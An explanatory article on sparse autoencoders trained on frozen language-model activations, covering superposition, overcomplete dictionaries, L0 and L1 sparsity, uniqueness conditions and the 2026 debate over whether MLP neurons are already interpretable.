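# Sparse autoencoders on frozen model activations: architecture, overcomplete dictionaries and L0 sparsity

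## Background: activations, features and dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. The language model is frozen, meaning its weights do not change during this training. At a given point in the model, the activations for each token form a vector of numbers. The autoencoder learns to approximate each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually contains many more directions than the vector has entries. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or legal language, so that they can read a vector as a short list of concepts.

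Sparse autoencoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer what a neural network computes from its internals. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies on language alone, whose conclusions differ on how useful the method is.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on every token has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself; each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The layers come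 in blocks of two. An attention layer moves information from one token to another, and then an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. If $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after block $i$, and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of the block's attention and MLP layers, then

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}.$$

After the last block the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

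The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The MLP layer contains a wider hidden layer, typically with four times as many units as the stream has dimensions. These units, called neurons, apply a nonlinear function to weighted sums of the stream's entries, and a matrix then maps their values back down to the width of the stream. Researchers can record values before or after this mapping. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the neurons' values before the mapping "MLP activations" and the result after it "MLP output".

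A single entry of an activation vector may have a meaning of its own, depending on where in the model the vector was recorded. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special, or what is called a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, changes its entries without changing the model's behaviour. So there is little reason to expect entry 37 of the residual stream to mean anything in particular, though neuron 37 of an MLP layer might.

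### One neuron, four kinds of text

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied about the simplest language model that has neurons, a transformer with one block and 512 neurons, trained at the AI company Anthropic. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, so someone who sees it fire learns very little about what the model is processing. Vision models also have polysemantic neurons. A well-known one in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

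Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent this by training models in which very few neurons fire at a time, but gave up because such models can still reach a lower loss with polysemantic neurons. Take a model with a single neuron, either on or off, and text with four equally common contexts A, B, C and D, each followed by its own characteristic token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly there and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average cross-entropy loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training minimises loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. From this and from their experiments, they concluded that changes to the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, and they turned to decomposing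 a model after training.

### Features as directions

The usual alternative to treating neurons as the unit of analysis is to use directions in activation space. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Korean" or "this noun is plural". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define and considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any. They assume that each feature has its own direction $W_f$, and that when several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation is the sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \ldots$ The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

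This assumption only requires the activation vector to be a weighted sum of feature directions, with the feature strengths as weights. The model can compute those strengths in a complicated, nonlinear way, for example when it detects that a text is in Korean. A neuron with a clear meaning is the special case in which a feature's direction lies along one axis.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that models fit in more features by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues built tiny networks to test whether this can happen, including one that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active,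 but began to store additional ones in overlapping directions when the features were rarely active. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so storing more of them can be worth the interference.

Superposition would explain why one neuron responds to both citations and Korean, since a model with more features than neurons must use many of its neurons for several features each. It cannot fully explain polysemantic neurons, because the one-neuron calculation above produces one without superposition. Superposition also remains a hypothesis for real language models, and even the premise that neurons make poor units of analysis is disputed. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and the circuits they found using its MLP neurons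 were as sparse and as faithful as those from sparse autoencoders.

### The dictionary equation

Suppose that the hypothesis is right and that nobody knows the directions. Finding them from recorded activations alone is the task of dictionary learning, which Bricken and colleagues write as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation for one token, a vector of $n$ numbers. The bias vector $\mathbf{b}$ and the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each of length one, are the same for every token. The coefficient $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ varies by token and gives the amount of direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in the activation. The dictionary is overcomplete when $m$ exceeds $n$, and the ratio $m/n$ is the expansion factor. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on their 512 neurons with expansion factors from 1 to 256, which gives 512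 to 131,072 directions.

In a sparse autoencoder, each coefficient is the value of one hidden unit, called a latent. Much of the literature, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, also uses "feature" for these units. It is safer to use "feature" for what the language model represents and "latent" for what the autoencoder has learned, because users of the method need to find out whether the two match.

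In one dictionary of 4,096 latents, a single latent is a good match for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those where its value exceeds 5. The latent's direction is spread over many neurons, with weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 of them. When Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic among their twenty strongest examples, they found only one, and it had a single Arabic example. They chose this case because script is easy to check by computer, so it shows that such latents exist but is weak evidence about the typical latent.

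### How a sparse autoencoder differs from an ordinary one

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the input into a code, the values of a middle layer, and a decoder reconstructs the input from that code. The middle layer is usually narrower than the input, so the network has to compress the input by keeping only what matters most for reconstruction. If the layers are linear, the best such code spans the same subspace as principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the directions along which data vary most.

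This kind of compression does not help with superposition, because a middle layer of 100 units supplies at most 100 directions, and the task requires more directions than the activation has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder therefore usually has a middle layer wider than its input, such as the 4,096 latents for 512 neurons in the example above. Since a wide enough network can copy its input and learn nothing, a sparse autoencoder also allows only a few of its thousands of latents to be non-zero for any given token.

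### L0, L1 and the sparsity-reconstruction curve

Two quantities measure how well a dictionary works, and improving one tends to worsen the other. The first, reconstruction error, is the squared distance $\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2$ between the activation and the autoencoder's copy $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, averaged over many tokens. This number is hard to compare across models because their activations differ in scale. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, therefore also gives the error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. A value of 0 means a perfect copy, and 1 means the autoencoder does no better than that constant prediction.

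The second quantity is sparsity, measured by L0, the number of latents that are non-zero for a token, again usually given as an average. A related measure, L1, is the sum of the latents' absolute values. If three latents are active with values 3, 1 and 0.5, then L0 is 3 and L1 is 4.5. If the smallest value shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, L1 falls to 4.4, but L0 stays at 3 until that value reaches exactly zero. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, relies on the effects of small changes like this, so it cannot minimise L0 directly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the early training method therefore penalises L1, and that researchers then use L0 to evaluate the result.

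With an L1 penalty, a coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) shows that, at an expansion factor of 32, higher values of $\lambda$ give a lower L0 and a larger error. Each trained autoencoder is one point on a plot of error against L0, and the points together trace the sparsity-reconstruction curve. Lower is better on both axes, so a training method counts as an improvement if its curve lies closer to the bottom left corner. Comparing two autoencoders by error alone would be misleading, because having more active latents makes reconstruction easier.

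Researchers have used this curve to argue for most new architectures, but it is a limited guide. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, call it "necessary but not sufficient" and point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could in theory copy every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1. Such a dictionary could simply store a separate direction for each activation that ever occurs, which would reveal nothing about how the model represents anything. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a more practical failure on artificial data with known features. When L0 was lower than the true number of active features, a trained autoencoder reached a smaller error than a dictionary made of the correct directions, so the wrong dictionary scored better on the curve.

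### From visual cortex to language models

Sparse coding with an overcomplete dictionary began as a theory about brains. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to patterns at a particular place, orientation and scale. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that a code that represents natural images with sparse activity would produce cells like these. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examines codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The elements of such a code overlap, and because activity must be sparse, only those needed to represent a given image are active.

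Researchers applied versions of the idea to language processing well before the current wave of work. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to sparse sentence embeddings from 2018, and in 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual streams of all layers of a language model at once. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from Conjecture, is the direct ancestor of today's method. Lee Sharkey and colleagues posted it in 2022, a few months after *Toy Models of Superposition*. They generated artificial activations from known feature directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained an autoencoder with a single hidden layer and an L1 penalty, and scored it by finding the learned direction most similar to each true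 one and averaging the similarities.

On artificial data, the network recovered the true directions, provided that the L1 coefficient lay within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. This surprised the researchers, who had half expected it to copy its input well using the wrong directions. Activations from a small six-layer transformer gave results different enough from those on the artificial data that the researchers published that part as incomplete.

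Two papers in 2023 applied the method to trained language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had a language model describe each latent from examples of text and then predict, from the description alone, where else the latent would fire. By this test, the latents were on average easier to interpret than the stream's axes, random directions or principal components. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. This may be due to a weakness in the autoencoders or in the test, since late features are often easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that triggers them.

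*Towards Monosemanticity* followed in October, using the one-block model and 8 billion recorded activations. Bricken and colleagues had tried several classical dictionary learning algorithms, which search at length for the best coefficients for each activation. They preferred the cruder autoencoder, partly because it scales easily to billions of examples. They also worried that the classical algorithms were too strong. Finding the sparsest exact solution is an NP-hard problem, with no known efficient general method, and a language model is certainly not solving it between layers. A powerful search might therefore extract structure that the model cannot use. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

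## Why the code has to be sparse

The dictionary equation has far more unknowns than equations. For example, an activation of 512 numbers gives 512 equations, while a dictionary of 4,096 directions has 4,096 unknown coefficients. Even with the correct directions, infinitely many codes, or sets of coefficients, would therefore reproduce the activation. Requiring the code to be sparse selects one of them. We can prove mathematically when this selection is unambiguous, but whether it selects the right code depends on the assumption that a language model's own features are rarely active.

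### Copying the input

A wide autoencoder trained only to minimize reconstruction error can reach zero error by copying the activation, but the copy is no easier to interpret than the original. In most sparse autoencoders the latents cannot be negative, so a perfect copy takes two latents for each entry of the activation. One is active when the entry is positive and the other when it is negative. Each active latent equals the entry's absolute value, and its direction points along the entry's axis with the matching sign. For an activation with 512 entries, this takes 1,024 latents, about 512 of which are active on each token.

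A small example shows how many codes can fit the same input. Take three directions of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

$$\mathbf d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \mathbf d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The three dictionary directions add up to zero, so adding the same number $t$ to all three coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and every code of the form $(2+t,\;t,\;t)$ reproduces the input $(2,0)$ exactly. With $t=1$ the code is $(3,1,1)$, which overshoots along $\mathbf d_1$ and cancels the excess with the other two directions. With $t=-2$ it is $(0,-2,-2)$, which does not use $\mathbf d_1$. Only $t=0$ gives a code with an L0 of 1. That code, $(2,0,0)$, is also the simplest description of the input, which lies along $\mathbf d_1$ and has length 2. If the coefficients cannot be negative,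 L1 equals $2+3t$ and is smallest at $t=0$, so in this case a penalty on L1 leads to the same code as a limit on L0.

A larger dictionary leaves more freedom in choosing the code for a given activation. Three directions in two dimensions leave one free number, $t$, while 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions leave at least 3,584.

Researchers do not know the feature directions in advance, and reconstruction error cannot identify them even when the dictionary is not overcomplete. Suppose a model has two neurons and two features, with feature directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. These directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition, yet both neurons respond to both features. The neuron axes and the feature directions reconstruct every activation equally well. But when only one feature is active, the neuron axes need two coefficients and the feature directions need one. Counting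 the non-zero coefficients therefore distinguishes the two dictionaries, so sparsity is useful even without superposition.

### When a sparse code is unique

Choosing the sparsest code only settles the matter if no other code is equally sparse. David Donoho and Michael Elad published a condition for this in 2003. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between two directions in the dictionary, meaning the largest absolute value of their dot product. It is 0 if all directions are at right angles and 1 if two of them lie on the same line. If a code reproduces the input exactly and has fewer than

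$$\frac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right)$$

non-zero coefficients, then every other exact code has more of them.

The proof is short. Suppose that two different codes, each with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients, reproduce the same input. Their difference $\mathbf h$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, and the directions weighted by those entries cancel out, so $\sum_j h_j\mathbf d_j=0$. Let $h_i$ be the largest entry in size. Taking the dot product of this equation with $\mathbf d_i$ gives

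$$|h_i| = \Big|\sum_{j\neq i} h_j\,(\mathbf d_i\cdot\mathbf d_j)\Big| \le (2k-1)\,\mu\,|h_i|,$$

because the sum has at most $2k-1$ non-zero terms and none exceeds $\mu|h_i|$. This requires $k$ to be at least $\tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$. Below that number, two such codes cannot exist.

Each pair of the three directions in the plane has an overlap of 0.5, so the bound is 1.5 and guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single non-zero coefficient. The bound cannot be improved here, because the input $2\mathbf d_1+\mathbf d_2$ has three exact codes with an L0 of 2, which are $(2,1,0)$, $(1,0,-1)$ and $(0,-1,-2)$. Only $(2,1,0)$ has no negative coefficients, so the usual ban on negative latents removes some ambiguity that sparsity leaves.

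The guarantee is weak for dictionaries of realistic size. With 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the largest overlap between two directions is at least about 0.041, so the guarantee covers at most 12 active latents. Researchers often train dictionaries with a much higher L0. However, this limit allows for the worst possible arrangement of directions. If every set of 512 directions is linearly independent, as is true of directions drawn at random, exact codes are unique up to an L0 of 256. But real autoencoders never reconstruct exactly, and two nearly parallel directions can replace one another with very little added error.

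These results also assume the dictionary is known, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn it. Cunningham and colleagues cite theory and Conjecture's experiments on artificial data to support the claim that an L1 penalty can recover the true directions. The researchers built the activations in those experiments from a few features at a time, but a language model's activations aren't guaranteed to have that structure.

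### Are a model's features rarely active?

The main reason to expect features to be rarely active is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared only when features were rarely active, because features that are active together interfere with each other. Suppose a model stores features along random directions in $n$ dimensions and reads each one by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. Each other active feature of strength 1 adds an error of typical size $1/\sqrt n$. The errors from $k$ such features partly cancel, so their total is typically about $\sqrt{k/n}$. In 512 dimensions, 20 other active features produce an error of about 0.2 in reading a feature of strength 1, and 512 produce an error as large as the feature itself. If a model has many more features than dimensions,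 this is a reason to expect that few are active at once.

Direct evidence is harder to get because nobody has a list of a model's true features to count. Some concepts, such as Arabic script, are rare. Others, such as a token's part of speech or its position in the text, apply to every token. A sparse code can represent such a property only by using some of its few active latents for it on every token.

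The argument also depends on activations being weighted sums of feature directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, offers counterexamples using steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks depending on the length it is scaled to. This should not happen if a direction has one meaning and its length only gives the strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but steer towards an unrelated task when added together.

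Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they show what a model can do with a direction but provide little evidence of how often its ordinary activations work like this. Sparse autoencoders also rest on a somewhat more modest assumption than the claim Hewitt targets. *Methodological disaster zone*, a text on Stanford University's website, describes this assumption as being that networks store "at least some" of their features as directions that may overlap. But an autoencoder can't identify which features those are, so it will fit directions to the rest of the activation too.

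### Training without the penalty

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether sparsity matters in a real model by training a dictionary with the sparsity penalty coefficient set to zero. They used a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, which the model should complete with "Bob". They tried to make the model respond as if the other person were Vanessa instead of Bob, while changing as few latents as possible.

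They first ran the model on the sentence with Vanessa in it and recorded the latents for each token. Then they ran it on the sentence with Bob, stopped at the same layer, and edited the residual stream $\mathbf x$ of each token:

$$\mathbf x' = \mathbf x+\sum_{j\in F}\left(\bar c_j-c_j\right)\mathbf d_j .$$

Here $c_j$ is the value of latent $j$ in the Bob sentence, $\bar c_j$ is its value in the Vanessa sentence, and $F$ is the set of edited latents. An automated search over 50 examples ordered the latents so that each additional edit usually brought the model's predictions closer to those for the Vanessa sentence. The remaining distance is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical.

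In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the sparse dictionaries reached a given distance from the target with fewer edits than principal components did, and the edits were smaller in total. The dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, as one would expect if the difference between Bob and Vanessa is spread over a large share of the latents when nothing keeps the code sparse. But dictionaries with a higher penalty coefficient reconstructed the activations less accurately, so the predictions stayed further from the target even after every edit.

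This is good evidence that the sparsity penalty, and not just the width of the dictionary, makes edits more precise, although the task is narrow and the model is small. It does not show that each latent corresponds to one feature, because a latent that combined several features of the name "Vanessa" would make the editing even easier.

### Sparse codes that explain nothing

A finite version of the infinitely wide dictionary that Karvonen and colleagues describe could give each activation its own latent, which would take 8 billion latents for the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used. Two Korean sentences would then activate entirely different latents, and the code would not show that they share a language. Real dictionaries are far narrower, but widening one can still make the code sparser by replacing general latents with more specific ones, a tendency known as feature splitting.

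A more practical problem arises when two features often occur together. Imagine a model with one feature for Korean text and another for recipes, trained on a corpus in which most of the Korean text consists of recipes. Let the two directions, $\mathbf k$ and $\mathbf r$, be at right angles. On a Korean recipe both features have strength 1, and the activation is $\mathbf k+\mathbf r$. Two dictionaries can reproduce it exactly:

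| Latents | Values | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf k$ and $\mathbf r$ separately | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| one merged latent, $(\mathbf k+\mathbf r)/\sqrt2$ | $\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1.41 |

The merged latent is sparser by both measures and reconstructs no worse, even though the model has two features. If the dictionary has room, it can contain the merged latent alongside separate ones for Korean and for recipes. Someone examining the recipe latent would then find that it responds to recipes in general but, for no apparent reason, not to Korean ones. This resembles a well-studied fault called absorption.

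Merging the two features adds no reconstruction error only if they keep the same relative strength. If the recipe feature has a strength of 0.5 in some text while the Korean feature stays at 1, the merged latent misses a tenth of the activation's squared length. The harder training pushes for sparsity, the more of this error can remain, which is one reason that too low an L0 produces wrong latents. If the two features always occurred together at the same relative strength, no number of recorded activations could separate them. A researcher would have to check whether later layers of the model process them differently.

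### The dispute over neurons

Dictionaries became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misdiagnosis. Cammarata had helped write the research that made polysemantic neurons well known, and presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. It starts with Inception v1, the image classifier with the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

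Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that is short of neurons should store unrelated features together. The smaller versions instead had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends step by step from one thing to closely related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only that the neuron detected "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

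Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate for language models, based on Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have negative as well as positive values, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata warns that the Qwen3-32B percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. This is a serious limitation because the dispute is about whether a neuron's uses are related.

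Newsroom America (2026), a news site summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports Cammarata's new explanation that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. It also reports doubts from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons was still an open question.

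#### How many neurons a model uses

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They take this to mean that neurons are already sparse in their effects, without a second network to make them so.

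*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the result came from a single model and that the remaining 7.8% was 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. Another expert, which processes every token, was left intact. Including it raises the share of neurons kept to about 18%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

The group then tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each family of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number in use on each token went up:

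| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In the largest Gemma 3 model, this comes to about 4,600 neurons in each of 62 layers. That list is too long for anyone to read as an explanation of one token, whatever fraction of the layer it represents.

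Far fewer neurons may be enough to explain a single behaviour. Arora and colleagues accounted almost completely for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons. They suggest that earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders because those comparisons treated the entries of the MLP output, which is not a privileged basis, as neurons. Circuits made from the actual neuron values were about 100 times smaller.

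#### Whether short descriptions fit

A small number of active units is only useful if people can tell what they do. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and how later ones use it, and grouped its activity into what they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model distinguished text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a vague description such as "legal language" would often be enough to tell the two apart.

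In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, replaced its values with ones predicted from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, it repaired 73% of what was possible. The descriptions were less precise for weak activations, and they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the critic testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents the Goodfire results rest on and proposed repeating the tests on gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Researchers want interpretability largely to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description that fits ordinary text may not hold.

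Some of the disagreement comes from whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at what the neuron outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, whatever made it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only these two subjects, and an automated description of the text on which it fires did not mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

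Neurons also do reasonably well in practical use. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. An autoencoder's advantage over neurons therefore has to be large enough to justify training a dictionary.

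#### Superposition in the residual stream

None of these measurements rules out superposition elsewhere in the model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic two months before Cammarata's essay, still treat neurons as polysemantic and superposition as real. They study how unrelated features can appear strongly connected in the model's weights because all features have to pass through a residual stream with relatively few dimensions. This problem would remain even with a perfect dictionary.

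Linsefors (2026) proposes in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that both camps may be partly right, because features may overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that overlap in both places would create too much interference, and that the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains. The residual stream also needs compression more, because it is narrower than the MLP layer and carries the results of every earlier layer. Linsefors also cites results from a Goodfire method that breaks the MLP weights into separate components, in which fewer components were in use than there are neurons.

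If Linsefors is right, the case for sparse autoencoders depends on where researchers apply them. In an MLP layer, the model already computes the neuron values, so researchers don't have to infer a code, and a dictionary is worth using only if it is easier to interpret than the neurons. The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers still have to choose among infinitely many possible codes.

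## Collecting activations from a frozen model

Researchers collect activations by running text through a trained language model and recording the vector at one chosen place, in either the neurons or the residual stream, for each token. The model is frozen, so training the autoencoder does not change the model's behavior. The autoencoder's loss depends only on how well it reproduces the recorded vectors and how sparse its code is, not on what the model goes on to predict.

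### Output effects as a check

The model's output can therefore serve as a separate test of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues interpreted a latent from the text that activates it, then removed its contribution by replacing $\mathbf x$ with $\mathbf x - f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf d_i$ and let the model finish its computation. If the interpretation is right, the model's predictions should change accordingly. For example, one latent is active on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Its direction makes fragments such as "Qg" and "zA", which are plausible continuations of base64, more likely to come next.

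They also ran a larger test with the language model Claude. They gave it a description of a latent and 100 tokens, half of them random and half strongly promoted by the latent, and asked which tokens would plausibly follow. The median score was 0.74 for latents and 0.53 for neurons, where guessing gives 0.5. The test left out each latent's ten most promoted tokens, but it was not fully independent, because Claude had seen those tokens when it wrote the description.

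Some researchers give up part of this check to get more useful latents. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained on recorded vectors first and then fine-tuned a few autoencoders "end to end". They added a loss term, the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions when the autoencoder's copy replaces the activation. The language model's weights stay frozen, but training now favors latents that matter for its predictions. Good predictions with the copy in place are partly a result of this training objective, so they are weaker evidence.

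Recorded vectors also leave out information that would help a sparse autoencoder find the directions the model uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer fire on a token, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these outputs, with the correct number of latents and L0, and compared each true vector with the most similar learned direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.47, where 1 means the same direction. A transcoder, a similar network that predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71.

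### Why not train a sparse model?

If a language model were easy to read to begin with, nobody would need to decompose it. The main theoretical objection is the one-neuron example from the background section, in which training prefers a polysemantic neuron. The calculation works for any number of contexts. Suppose there are $N$ equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, and the neuron fires in $k$ of them. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. When the neuron fires, the best the model can do is to give each of $k$ tokens a probability of $1/k$, which costs $\ln k$. Otherwise it has to choose among the other $N-k$ tokens. The average loss is

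$$L(k)=\frac{k}{N}\ln k+\frac{N-k}{N}\ln(N-k).$$

With four contexts, this gives the losses from that example, 0.82 for $k=1$ and 0.69 for $k=2$. The difference is larger with 100 contexts. A neuron that fires in one context lowers the loss only from 4.61 to 4.55. One that fires in half of them lowers it to 3.91, because an on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time.

Real models have many neurons, but those neurons are still polysemantic if very few fire at once. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even when they let only one fire at a time, which rules out superposition. When there are more contexts than neurons, a model does better if each neuron responds to several contexts than if it ignores most of them.

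This argument does not apply to the autoencoder because it minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy. Suppose the one-neuron model had to predict a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the other three. When $g$ tokens remain possible, its best prediction is $1/g$ for each, with a squared error of $1-1/g$. The average error is $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12$ for the neuron that responds to one context, and also $\tfrac12$ for the neuron that responds to two. The polysemantic neuron therefore has no advantage under squared error, and the monosemantic one can do better when some features matter more than others.

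The case against sparse activations now looks weaker than it did in 2023. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe neurons from their sparse transformer and use the descriptions to tell text that activates a neuron from text that does not. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 67% for neurons from one with the same number of neurons. However, they trained on simple children's stories, where 8,192 neurons per layer may be close to one per concept, and a model of general text would have to represent far more concepts.

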